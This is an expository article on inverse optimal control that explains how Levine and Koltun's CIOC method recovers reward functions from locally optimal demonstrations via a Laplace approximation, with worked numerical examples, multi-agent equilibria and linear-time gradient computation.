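# Recovering reward functions from locally optimal demonstrations in stochastic and multi-agent settings

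## Inferring a reward from behaviour that is only locally optimal

Inverse optimal control, which computer scientists more often call inverse reinforcement learning, is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent may be a robot arm or a person driving a car, and the record, called a *demonstration*, is the agent's sequence of states and actions. Most methods assume that the agent behaved as well as possible, or nearly so. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) made the weaker assumption that no small change to the behaviour would have improved it.

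The ingredients come from ordinary control theory. A *state* is a list of numbers that sums up the situation at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. An *action* is what the agent chooses at that moment: how far to turn the wheel, how hard to press the pedals. The *dynamics* are the rule that yields the next state, $x_t = F(x_{t-1}, u_t)$, and a *reward function* $r$ scores each pair of state and action. The rewards add up over a fixed number of steps $T$, the horizon. From a starting state $x_0$, the agent's *forward problem* is to find the actions

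$$\mathbf{u}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, u_t).$$

In the inverse problem, the observer sees the actions and wants to find $r$. Searching all possible functions would be hopeless, so the observer usually writes the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are known functions of state and action (such as speed, distance from the centre of the lane, or closeness to the car in front), leaving only the weights unknown. Control engineers often speak of a cost that the agent minimises, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

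Recovering a reward, rather than copying actions, can help a robot act in situations the expert never demonstrated. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. If the robot learns to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets it has never seen, whereas learning "turn right here" would leave it stuck at the first junction the expert never visited.

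Inferring rewards from behaviour is appealing in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, because people find their preferences hard to specify. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems must understand those preferences to be useful, and that the usual assumption of a nearly optimal human is a serious limitation because people are often still learning what they like. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always produces an incorrect reward.

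The problem is older than reinforcement learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) sought every performance index under which a given control law is optimal, and gave a complete answer for linear systems with one control variable and a quadratic loss. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the question for Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, and had to address the fact that many rewards fit any one policy. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) replaced the perfect agent with a noisy one in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Levine and Koltun extended the noisy-agent model to continuous states and actions, and dropped the requirement of global optimality.

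### Local and global optimality

With deterministic dynamics, the starting state and the actions determine every later state. For a given starting state, the total reward is therefore a function of the actions alone, $r(\mathbf{u})$. This function can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is a possible action sequence and the height is its total reward. The landscape has many dimensions, since a drive of 100 steps with two controls is one point in a 200-dimensional space. An action sequence is *globally optimal* if it is at the highest peak, and *locally optimal* if it is at any peak, even a low one, where no small change to the actions raises the total reward but a very different sequence might.

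Levine and Koltun illustrate this with a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route to the destination. Any small change to the steering would make the trip worse, although a different route would make it better. The turns are good evidence of how the driver trades speed against comfort and clearance, but the route is poor evidence of preference because the driver may not know about the faster road. An observer who treats the entire trip as optimal has to explain the route as a preference, such as a dislike of motorways, and will distort the reward weights to make the route look optimal.

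Every global optimum is also a local one, so demonstrations good enough for the older methods are good enough here too. But if the driver did choose the best route, that choice was informative about tolls and traffic, and a local method makes no use of it. Levine and Koltun concede that methods which exploit global optimality can learn more from each example when the examples are globally optimal. They also suggest that experts may find local optimality easier to demonstrate in complex tasks. This is plausible, but the driver example only illustrates the idea and isn't evidence for it.

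Two kinds of derivative describe how the total reward changes around a demonstration. The *gradient*, $\mathbf{g} = \partial r / \partial \mathbf{u}$, gives the slope of the reward with respect to each action at each time step. The *Hessian*, $\mathbf{H} = \partial^2 r / \partial \mathbf{u}^2$, gives the curvatures, including how the slope along one action shifts when another action changes (for example, braking earlier changes how much a later steering adjustment would increase the reward). If the gradient is zero and the Hessian is negative definite, meaning that the reward curves downward in every direction, the action sequence is a local optimum. The size of the gradient indicates how far the demonstration is from a local optimum, and the Hessian indicates how sharply peaked that optimum is.

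A landscape with a single action shows how little these derivatives reveal about distant ground. Let

$$r(u) = -(u^2 - 1)^2 + 0.3\,u.$$

It has two local maxima, one near $u = 1.04$ with height 0.31 and one near $u = -0.96$ with height $-0.29$. The slope is zero at both, and the curvatures are similar, about $-8.9$ and $-7.1$. Someone who knew only the slope and curvature at $-0.96$ could not tell that a higher maximum exists. This is a handicap for an agent choosing what to do, but it helps an observer of the driver with the poor route, because the route then has no influence on the inferred reward.

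### A model of imperfect behaviour

Real demonstrations do not sit exactly on a summit of any kind. Hands wobble and attention drifts. An observer who insisted on exact optimality could find that one wobble rules out every reward except useless ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere. What the observer needs is a model in which mistakes happen but expensive mistakes are rare. Levine and Koltun take theirs from Ziebart and colleagues. In this *maximum-entropy model* the probability of an action sequence rises exponentially with its total reward:

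$$P(\mathbf{u} \mid x_0) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_t r(x_t,u_t)\Big), \qquad Z = \int e^{r(\tilde{\mathbf{u}})}\, d\tilde{\mathbf{u}}.$$

The *partition function* $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials over all possible action sequences, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Two sequences with the same total reward are equally likely. A sequence with one unit less reward is about 2.7 times less likely, and one with five units less is about 148 times less likely. The agent therefore almost always chooses a sequence whose reward is much higher than the rest, and chooses nearly at random when all the rewards are about the same. Doubling every reward keeps the ranking of the sequences the same but makes the agent choose the better ones more consistently.

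The name "maximum entropy" comes from the derivation. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Ziebart and colleagues considered all distributions over paths whose average feature totals match those of the demonstrations, and chose the one with the highest entropy, reasoning that any other would build in preferences the data do not require. This choice yields the exponential formula. The formula is convenient for modelling people because it gives every demonstration some probability, even one that no sensible reward would make optimal. Gleave and Toyer (2022) stress this in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because humans so often fall short of the optimum in complex tasks. The formula above applies to deterministic dynamics. Random transitions require a different quantity, causal entropy, which is discussed later.

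There is some evidence that the model suits real people. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their origins and destinations. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.3% for a rival model that places the noise at each junction separately instead of over whole paths. Inferring what drivers care about therefore predicted their routes clearly better than assuming they only care about time. The advantage over the rival model was small but statistically significant.

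Noise alone does not explain the driver on the poor route, however. Random wobbles go in all directions and tend to cancel over many demonstrations, but a bad habit repeats. Suppose a better route would earn ten more units of reward. The model then makes the habitual route about 22,000 times less likely than the better one. If the driver takes the habitual route every morning, the observer can make the record probable only by changing the weights until that route looks good. This happens because $Z$ includes every alternative to the demonstration, near or far. An observer who compares the demonstration only with nearby alternatives does not have to distort the weights in this way.

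### Why the partition function is hard to compute

Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. A demonstration's log-probability is $r(\mathbf{u}) - \log Z$. The total reward $r(\mathbf{u})$ is easy to evaluate, but $Z$ is an integral over all action sequences that must be recomputed whenever the weights change.

On a road map, the computation is manageable because the algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues works backward from the destination and merges all the paths that pass through the same road segment. The work therefore depends on the number of segments, which was over 300,000 in their map of Pittsburgh, and not on the much larger number of paths. The obvious way to handle continuous states is to divide each dimension of the state into cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robot arm that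 moves in a plane has an angle and a velocity for each link, so at ten cells per dimension, two links need 10,000 cells, four need 100 million and six need a trillion. In Levine and Koltun's experiments, the grid version of the maximum-entropy method was intractable beyond two links.

They use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the probability density near the demonstration with a Gaussian that matches its slope and curvature. The integral of a Gaussian has a simple formula, so it can be computed without a grid. The Gaussian depends only on the density near the demonstration, so the demonstration doesn't have to be globally optimal.

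### Linear-quadratic problems

*Linear-quadratic problems* are a class of forward problem that can be solved exactly with little computation, and most methods in this field rely on that solution somewhere. In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and a quadratic cost penalises the squared distance of the state from a target and the squared size of the actions. Gammelli and colleagues present the solution as a backward recursion, called the Riccati recursion.

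At the final step, the remaining cost is a known quadratic function of the state. One step earlier, the best action minimises the sum of its own cost and the remaining cost of the state it leads to. Both costs are quadratic, so the best action is a fixed multiple of the current state, and the remaining cost from this step is also quadratic. The same calculation therefore works for every earlier step, back to the first.

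For example, let the state be a single number with $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, let each step cost $x_t^2 + u_t^2$, and let the final state cost $x^2$. One step before the end, the best action is $-0.5x$ and the remaining cost is $1.5x^2$. A step earlier, the action is $-0.6x$ and the cost is $1.6x^2$. A step before that, they are about $-0.615x$ and $1.615x^2$. The coefficients soon converge, and the cost approaches about $1.618x^2$. For larger systems the coefficients become matrices, but the state space still doesn't need a grid, and computation grows only linearly with the horizon.

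Near a given trajectory, smooth dynamics are nearly linear and a smooth reward is nearly quadratic. An observer who only looks near the demonstration can therefore use linear-quadratic methods, even though a car's dynamics are not linear and people's preferences are not exactly quadratic. If Gaussian noise disturbs the dynamics, the problem is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control.

### Several agents

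Two drivers who merge into the same lane each have their own reward, and each one's reward depends on what both of them do. No action sequence is best in itself any more. The usual substitute for optimality is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. If $J^i$ is the cost of agent $i$, $u^i$ its own actions and $u^{-i}$ those of everyone else, then at an equilibrium

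$$J^i(u^i, u^{-i}) \le J^i(\tilde{u}^i, u^{-i}) \quad \text{for every alternative } \tilde{u}^i \text{ and every agent } i.$$

The local version asks this only for small deviations. Recovering the agents' costs from a record of their interaction is an *inverse dynamic game*.

Writing the inequality with action sequences already assumes something about what the agents can see. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard cases. In *open-loop play*, each agent sees only the initial state and commits to a whole sequence of actions. In *feedback play*, each agent chooses its action at every step after seeing the current state, so an equilibrium consists of rules for acting rather than fixed sequences.

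For a single agent with an exact model and no disturbances, a fixed plan and a feedback rule produce the same behaviour. If wind pushes a robot off course, it carries on unchanged under a fixed plan but corrects its course under a feedback rule. With several agents, the distinction matters even without disturbances. In the open-loop games of *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic $N$-player differential games* (2026), the other players' actions stay fixed when one player deviates. In feedback play, the others see the changed state and respond to it, so an agent can act in order to provoke a response.

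When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, a backward recursion still finds the feedback equilibrium by solving for all the agents' choices together at each step. Outside that setting, feedback equilibria are generally far more complicated to compute than open-loop ones, according to *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025), and the two often differ greatly in general-sum games.

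An observer therefore has to decide whether the record came from feedback or open-loop play, which affects the inferred rewards. Suppose a driver moves close to a neighbouring car to make it slow down, closer than would be worthwhile if that car's movements were fixed. The expected reaction can explain this manoeuvre if the observer assumes feedback play, but open-loop play leaves no reaction to expect, so the same manoeuvre suggests that the driver cares little about clearance.

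## A quadratic approximation around each demonstration

For a single agent with deterministic dynamics, the hard part of fitting the maximum-entropy model is computing the integral $Z$. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates it from sampled trajectories. *Diversity in Action* (2020) describes a cruder method from Kuderer and colleagues, who replaced the whole distribution over trajectories with weighted spikes at the observed data points. Levine and Koltun's continuous inverse optimal control (CIOC) uses the Laplace approximation.

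### Deriving the likelihood

Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the demonstrated action sequence, a list of $d$ numbers, and let $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \tilde{\mathbf{u}} - \mathbf{u}$ be the difference between an alternative sequence and the demonstration. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the total reward of the alternative from the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ and the Hessian $\mathbf{H}$ at the demonstration:

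$$r(\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) \approx r(\mathbf{u}) + \mathbf{g}^T\boldsymbol{\delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\boldsymbol{\delta}^T\mathbf{H}\boldsymbol{\delta}.$$

The reward at each moment can still be any smooth function of state and action. Only the total, viewed as a function of small changes to the actions, has to be roughly quadratic. Substituting the expansion into $Z$ gives

$$Z \approx e^{r(\mathbf{u})}\int \exp\!\big(\mathbf{g}^T\boldsymbol{\delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\boldsymbol{\delta}^T\mathbf{H}\boldsymbol{\delta}\big)\,d\boldsymbol{\delta}.$$

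The factor $e^{r(\mathbf{u})}$ doesn't depend on $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, so it comes out of the integral and cancels with the numerator of the demonstration's probability, $e^{r(\mathbf{u})}/Z$. The approximate probability therefore depends only on the slope and curvature of the reward at the demonstration, not on the reward's value there.

The next step is to complete the square in the exponent:

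$$\mathbf{g}^T\boldsymbol{\delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\boldsymbol{\delta}^T\mathbf{H}\boldsymbol{\delta} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{g}^T\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{g} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\boldsymbol{\delta} + \mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{g})^T\mathbf{H}(\boldsymbol{\delta} + \mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{g}).$$

The first part is a constant. If the reward curves downward in every direction, the exponential of the second part is a Gaussian bell with covariance $(-\mathbf{H})^{-1}$, and its integral is $(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|-\mathbf{H}|^{-1/2}$, where the bars denote a determinant. Dividing $e^{r(\mathbf{u})}$ by the resulting $Z$ and taking logarithms yields the CIOC log-likelihood:

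$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{g}^T\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{g} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|-\mathbf{H}| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

With several demonstrations, the observer maximises the sum of their log-likelihoods.

The middle term of the published formula contains $\log|\mathbf{H}|$, but the preceding line of the paper has $|-\mathbf{H}|$. Changing the sign of $\mathbf{H}$, which has $d$ rows, multiplies its determinant by $(-1)^d$, so the error has no effect when $d$ is even. When $d$ is odd, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number at every proper peak. The erratum on Levine and Koltun's project page corrects a different equation, but Park and Levine give the term with the right sign in *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*. They also split the likelihood into a sum over time steps, which makes it fast to compute.

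### What each term rewards

The first term measures how much reward the agent could have gained by a small adjustment to the nearest peak. The fitted quadratic peaks at $\boldsymbol{\delta} = -\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{g}$, where the reward is higher than at the demonstration by $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{g}^T\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{g}$. The first term is minus this amount. The same slope can mean a small loss or a large one, depending on the curvature. With a slope of 2 and a curvature of $-100$, the peak is very close and the agent has lost 0.02 units of reward. With a curvature of $-1$, the peak is further away and the loss is 2 units.

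The second term favours sharp peaks. The determinant of $-\mathbf{H}$ is the product of the curvatures along the principal directions, so it is large when the reward falls sharply in every direction away from the demonstration. The term arises because probabilities must sum to one, which makes a narrow bell curve taller than a wide one. It also stops the method from explaining every demonstration with a reward of zero. Halving all the weights of a linear reward halves the shortfall, so the first term alone would be best satisfied by setting every weight to zero.

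The balance between the terms determines the overall scale of the reward. Suppose the agent's shortfall is $q$ under some set of weights, and multiply all the weights by $c$. The log-likelihood becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = -cq + \tfrac{d}{2}\log c + \text{constant},$$

which is greatest at $c = d/(2q)$. At that scale the shortfall is $d/2$. In other words, if nothing else restricts the weights, the fitted reward always implies that the agent lost half a unit for each number it had to choose, averaged over the demonstrations. For the drive of 100 steps with two controls, that comes to 100 units.

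### One action and two weights

A small case makes it possible to do the whole fit by hand. The agent chooses a single number $u$, such as how far to press a pedal, and its reward is

$$r(u) = -\theta_1(u-1)^2 - \theta_2u^2.$$

The first part of the reward is highest at $u = 1$ and the second at $u = 0$. The slope is $g = -2\theta_1(u-1) - 2\theta_2u$ and the curvature is $H = -2(\theta_1+\theta_2)$ everywhere. The reward is quadratic, so the approximation is exact, and the model's actions follow a Gaussian with mean $\theta_1/(\theta_1+\theta_2)$ and variance $1/(2(\theta_1+\theta_2))$.

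Suppose the observer has two demonstrations, 0.7 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.8 and their average squared distance from the mean is 0.01. The best Gaussian has the same mean and variance, so $\theta_1/(\theta_1+\theta_2) = 0.8$ and $\theta_1+\theta_2 = 50$. The weights are therefore $\theta_1 = 40$ and $\theta_2 = 10$. The mean of the demonstrations determines the ratio of the weights, and their spread determines the size. Some other choices are worse, as these averages per demonstration show:

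| $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Peak | Slope term | Curvature term | $\mathcal{L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 1.96 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.8 | −0.50 | 2.30 | 0.88 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.8 | −1.00 | 2.65 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.5 | −5.00 | 2.30 | −3.62 |

The first three rows have the peak in the right place and differ only in how consistent the agent is assumed to be. The last row has the same sharpness as the best fit, but its peak is in the wrong place and it fits far worse.

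If we keep only the demonstration at 0.7, any weights in the ratio 7 to 3 put the peak exactly on it, so the slope term is zero however large the weights are. The curvature term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2(\theta_1+\theta_2))$, keeps growing with the weights, so no finite weights give the best fit. The width of the bell represents the agent's sloppiness. We can't estimate it from a single demonstration, which has no spread and is also what an agent that hit its target perfectly would have produced.

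Longer demonstrations usually avoid this problem. The drive has 200 slopes, one for each control at each step, and if the driver's hands wobbled, ten feature weights can't bring all 200 to zero at once. The leftover slopes stop the weights from growing indefinitely, as the second demonstration did above. The problem returns when a numerical optimiser generates the demonstrations from the same features, because then the slopes are zero to many decimal places. A penalty on large weights stops the growth, but the recovered scale then partly reflects the penalty. Whether the scale is worth recovering depends on identifiability.

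Overly large weights can cause practical problems. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) tested an older maximum-entropy method whose weights grew much larger than needed. In that case, the growth occurred because the method sharpens its probabilities step by step as it learns. In a simulated course with four obstacles, the weight on avoiding them became so large that paths starting behind the obstacles never reached the target.

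### Why the slope alone is not enough

A popular family of simpler methods, called inverse KKT, ignores the curvature and chooses the weights that make the slopes at the demonstrations as small as possible. The name refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints. According to *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024), even very little noise can lead these methods to completely different weights, as an earlier study of a planar two-joint robot found.

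The one-action example shows how this can happen. A method that only minimises slopes has to fix the scale of the weights, or it would set them all to zero. Suppose it fixes $\theta_2$ at 1 and chooses the $\theta_1$ that minimises the sum of the squared slopes at 0.7 and 0.9. This gives $\theta_1 = 3$, which puts the peak at 0.75 instead of 0.8. If the demonstrations are 0.6 and 1.0, with the same mean but twice the deviation, $\theta_1$ falls to 1.5 and the peak moves to 0.6. Flat rewards have small slopes everywhere, so the more the agent's actions vary, the more a slope-only fit is biased towards a flat reward over a correct one. CIOC recovers the ratio of 4 to 1 in both cases, and its results differ only in that the second agent is estimated to be less precise.

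Bečanović and colleagues fix the problem differently, by searching for the weights together with an exactly stationary trajectory, one where the slope of the reward is zero, that lies as close as possible to the measured one. The method tolerated very large amounts of noise in simulated reaching movements. They note, though, that stationarity is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, since the slope is also zero at the bottom of a valley. The curvature term in the CIOC likelihood distinguishes a peak from a valley.

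### Two peaks of different heights

So far the approximation has introduced no error, because a quadratic reward has only one peak. Now suppose the reward has two peaks, at $u=-1$ and $u=1$, each with curvature $-100$, so that the model's actions near either peak follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1. The peak at $u=1$ is 3 units higher, but the demonstration is at $u=-1$.

In the exact model, $Z$ is the total area under both bells. The bells have the same width, so their areas are in the ratio of their heights, 1 to $e^{-3}$, or about 1 to 0.05. The agent therefore ends up near the left-hand peak about 4.7% of the time. If the left-hand peak were the only one, the log-density at its top would be 1.38. In the exact model it is about 3.05 lower, with 3 coming from the difference in height and 0.05 from the left-hand bell's own contribution to $Z$.

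CIOC uses only the slope and curvature of the reward at the demonstration, so it subtracts nothing for the right-hand peak. Here the slope is zero and the curvature is $-100$, which gives $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi = 1.38$ whether that peak is 3 units higher or 3,000.

The difference comes from where the expansion is centered and has little to do with using a Gaussian. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) also uses a quadratic expansion to compute the integral, but centers it at the best action, which a solver finds first. In the two-peak example, that would mean expanding around $u=1$, and the demonstration at $u=-1$ would then receive a penalty of 3, close to the exact figure. Expanding at the global optimum is also standard in mathematics, and is the setting for the theory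 in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2026).

CIOC's estimate of $Z$ is therefore wrong by a factor of about 21. But it is exactly right for an agent that has already arrived at the left-hand hill and whose actions vary around its top. CIOC assumes only local optimality in the sense that its formula gives the probability of the action given the hill and leaves out how the agent chose that hill.

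The exact model gives ten demonstrations at the lower peak a total penalty of about 30 units. When a driver takes the same poor route every morning, fitting the weights to reduce this kind of penalty distorts them. Under CIOC, raising the left-hand peak helps only if it also improves the slope or curvature at the demonstrations.

### The price of looking only nearby

If the agent does compare the peaks, CIOC discards the evidence in its choice between them. Suppose 1,000 demonstrations come from an agent that follows the exact two-peak model. About 953 will be near the right-hand peak and 47 near the left-hand one. An observer with the exact model could calculate the difference in height from these counts, since it is the natural logarithm of their ratio, 3.0. Both groups look the same to an observer using CIOC, because the slope and curvature are the same at both peaks.

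The approximation loses the most information about features that differ between local optima but stay constant around each one. Suppose a driver pays a toll of five euros to save ten minutes. A small change to the steering or speed leaves the toll at five euros, so the toll feature has no slope or curvature at the demonstration, and its weight doesn't appear in $\mathcal{L}$. Small changes to the controls do affect comfort and clearance, so the local fit can estimate their weights. The resulting reward applies to every state where the features have values, including those on routes the driver never took.

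Mehrdad and colleagues object to methods that sample trajectories only near the demonstration, because such samples may miss informative alternatives. Their own method solves the control problem under the current cost and compares the resulting trajectory with the demonstration, even if the two are far apart. This is sensible if the demonstrator knew about the alternatives, but we can't tell from the record of a single trip whether they did.

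### Where the approximation breaks

The Gaussian integral is finite only if the reward curves downward in every direction. At a valley or a saddle point, the reward curves upward in at least one direction, so the quadratic grows without bound and the integral is infinite. With one action, the logarithm of $-H$ is then undefined, so the failure is obvious. With two upward directions, the minus signs cancel in the determinant, and the formula returns an ordinary number even though the integral is infinite. The slope term can also become positive, so a steeper slope makes the demonstration look better. A program therefore has to check the sign of every principal curvature, not just the sign of the determinant.

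Upward curvature is common even in simple rewards. For example, a Gaussian bump around a goal is a natural choice of feature, but it curves downward only within one standard deviation of its centre. An agent still on its way to the goal is outside that region, where the bump curves upward, so some other part of the reward, such as a penalty on large actions, has to outweigh this upward curvature.

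A good reward puts the demonstrations on peaks, so the trouble arises mainly at the start of the search, when the weights are still guesses. Levine and Koltun add a dummy feature with no slope at the demonstrations and a curvature of $-1$ in every direction. They double its weight until every demonstration is on a peak, then gradually reduce it to zero, leaving only the real features. If the weight falls too fast, the Hessians become nearly singular and the computation unstable. The scheme has some theoretical support. If the reward is linear in its weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is concave in them wherever all the curvatures are negative, so the search can't get stuck at an inferior maximum within that region.

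CIOC can fail on ordinary behaviour when peaks overlap. Suppose the model's density is the sum of two equal bells with standard deviation 0.1 and centres 0.24 apart, which merge into one broad hump with a shallow dip in the middle. An action in the dip is only 9% less likely than one at either peak, but the curvature there is $+44$, so CIOC gives no value. At either peak, the formula gives a value about 40% too high because it leaves out much of the probability in the neighbouring bell.

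The shape of a single peak matters too. A driver who doesn't mind where the car is within a wide central strip has a reward with a flat top. If the top is completely flat, the curvature is zero and $\log|-\mathbf{H}|$ is minus infinity, so the approximation gives a perfectly placed car zero likelihood. A reward that falls in proportion to the distance from the lane centre has straight sides with no curvature and a sharp crease where the slope is undefined. Squared distances avoid both problems, and most of the features that Park and Levine use to model human running are squares of joint torques or of deviations from a target posture.

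Discontinuous features are worse still. A penalty of 1,000 for any collision has zero slope and zero curvature everywhere except at the moment of contact. A driver who passes ten centimetres from a wall therefore provides no evidence about the collision penalty, for the same reason that the toll drops out. Levine and Koltun say that such features are poorly suited to their method. The usual remedy is to replace the jump with a smooth slope that begins some distance from the wall. Jumps in the dynamics, as when a foot hits the ground, need similar smoothing. Park and Levine used a softened model of contact to help the optimiser that recreates running from the learned reward, which should also give the fit more usable derivatives.

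Long demonstrations are harder to approximate because small departures from a quadratic can add up over many actions. Katsevich and Katsevich write the exponent as $-\lambda f$, where $f$ has a fixed shape and $\lambda$ sets how sharply probability falls away from the optimum. The distribution generally concentrates near the optimum only if $d/\lambda$ is small, and a Gaussian approximates it accurately only if $d^2/\lambda$ is small. The drive has $d = 200$, so, ignoring constants, $\lambda$ must be well above 200 for concentration and well above 40,000 for an accurate Gaussian. The first correction from their series, which uses higher derivatives of the reward, reduces the second figure to about 2,800.

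These thresholds are conservative because they allow for unfavourable functions in which every action interacts with every other. If the reward splits into independent pieces, the errors in $\log Z$ grow only in proportion to $d$. An error in $\log Z$ also distorts the fit only to the extent that it varies with the weights, because a constant error does not change the best weights.

There is some evidence that the approximation reduces accuracy in practice. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compared CIOC on recorded highway driving with a method that draws sample trajectories from the same exponential model, using random steps that drift towards lower cost. Both methods used a weighted sum of hand-designed features as the cost. On one dataset, the typical error in a car's predicted position after three seconds was 0.99 metres for CIOC, 0.64 for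 sampling and 1.02 for assuming constant velocity. On a second dataset with more interaction between cars, the errors after four seconds were 4.53 metres for CIOC, 1.86 for sampling and 4.92 for constant velocity.

Xu and colleagues blame the quadratic approximation, which they consider too inaccurate for a complex cost. They can rule out the solver that turns a learned cost into a predicted trajectory, because a variant of their own method with the same solver had errors of only 0.79 and 1.87 metres. But their methods also learn by generating trajectories the same way they later predict them, so their weights, unlike CIOC's, can adapt to the predictor's quirks. One of the features, the distance to the nearest obstacle, is also not smooth where a different car becomes the nearest, which puts a method based on derivatives at a disadvantage. Prediction error can't distinguish between these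 explanations, because nobody knows the drivers' true rewards.

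## Computing the fit, and tests against known rewards

Evaluating the CIOC likelihood requires the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ and the Hessian $\mathbf{H}$ of the total reward with respect to the actions. These derivatives are awkward to compute because actions have delayed effects. For example, pressing a car's accelerator at step 3 burns fuel immediately, but it also changes the car's position and speed at every later step. Levine and Koltun compute the immediate and delayed effects separately and then combine them.

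### Gradients and Hessians in linear time

The reward at each step depends only on that step's state and action, so its own derivatives are easy. Let $\tilde{\mathbf{g}}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{H}}$ be the first and second derivatives with respect to the actions while the states stay fixed, and let $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{H}}$ be the derivatives with respect to the states. If no term of the reward mixes states with actions, the chain rule gives

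$$\mathbf{g} = \tilde{\mathbf{g}} + \mathbf{J}\hat{\mathbf{g}}, \qquad \mathbf{H} = \tilde{\mathbf{H}} + \mathbf{J}\hat{\mathbf{H}}\mathbf{J}^T + \check{\mathbf{H}}.$$

The Jacobian $\mathbf{J}$ describes how each action affects each later state, and $\check{\mathbf{H}}$ contains the second derivatives of the dynamics. Write $A_t = \partial x_t/\partial x_{t-1}$ and $B_t = \partial x_t/\partial u_t$. An action at step $s$ first changes the state through $B_s$, and every later step passes the change on through its own $A$:

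$$\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial u_s} = A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}B_s \quad \text{for } t > s.$$

The blocks of $\mathbf{J}$ are the transposes of these products. The paper prints this equation with the wrong indices, the error that Levine and Koltun correct on their project page.

A drive of 100 steps has about 5,000 such blocks, but the program never has to build them. It sweeps backward from the last step with a running total $z$, which starts at zero and carries the effect of all later rewards:

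$$[\mathbf{J}\hat{\mathbf{g}}]_t = B_t^T(\hat{g}_t + z_t), \qquad z_{t-1} = A_t^T(\hat{g}_t + z_t).$$

One sweep gives the whole gradient, and twice as many steps take twice as long.

The Hessian is harder because of $\check{\mathbf{H}}$. If a driver turns the wheel early on, the car's new direction changes how the accelerator affects its position fifty steps later. Such effects can link any pair of actions through the final state, so $\check{\mathbf{H}}$ can be a full matrix with no structure to exploit. Solving for $\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{g}$ then takes time proportional to the cube of the path length. Levine and Koltun set $\check{\mathbf{H}}$ to zero, which treats the dynamics as linear near the demonstration. The rest of $\mathbf{H}$ is still full, but it factors into matrices that are nonzero only on or to one side of the diagonal. Two passes along the path then solve the system and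 give the determinant in time proportional to the path length.

Linearisation seems to lose little accuracy. Levine and Koltun also ran the version without it and got similar results, and they consider that version practical for paths of moderate length. A program can also keep the missing term in linear time. The backward sweep already computes the weight for each step's second derivatives, so the program can add the weighted derivatives to that step's curvatures.

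### The same calculation as a control problem

With linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, the approximation is a linear-quadratic problem, so the Riccati recursion can evaluate the likelihood too. At each step, the recursion finds the best action for the current state and the curvature of the remaining reward around that action. The log-likelihood is the sum over steps of half the logarithm of the curvature, minus a penalty for deviating from the best action.

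In the earlier one-dimensional example, $x_t = x_{t-1} + u_t$ and each of the three steps costs $x_t^2 + u_t^2$. The best actions, from first to last, are about $-0.615x$, $-0.6x$ and $-0.5x$, and the curvatures are 5.2, 5 and 4. If the state starts at 1 and the demonstrator chooses $-0.5$, $-0.3$ and 0, the first action falls short of the best one by 0.115 and loses $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 5.2\cdot 0.115^2 \approx 0.035$. The state is then 0.5, where $-0.3$ is the best action. The last state is 0.2, where the best action is $-0.1$, so choosing 0 loses another 0.02. The total loss of 0.055 equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{g}^T\mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{g}$, and the product of the curvatures, 104, equals the determinant of the three-by-three matrix $-\mathbf{H}$. Together they give a log-likelihood of about $-0.49$ without forming the matrix.

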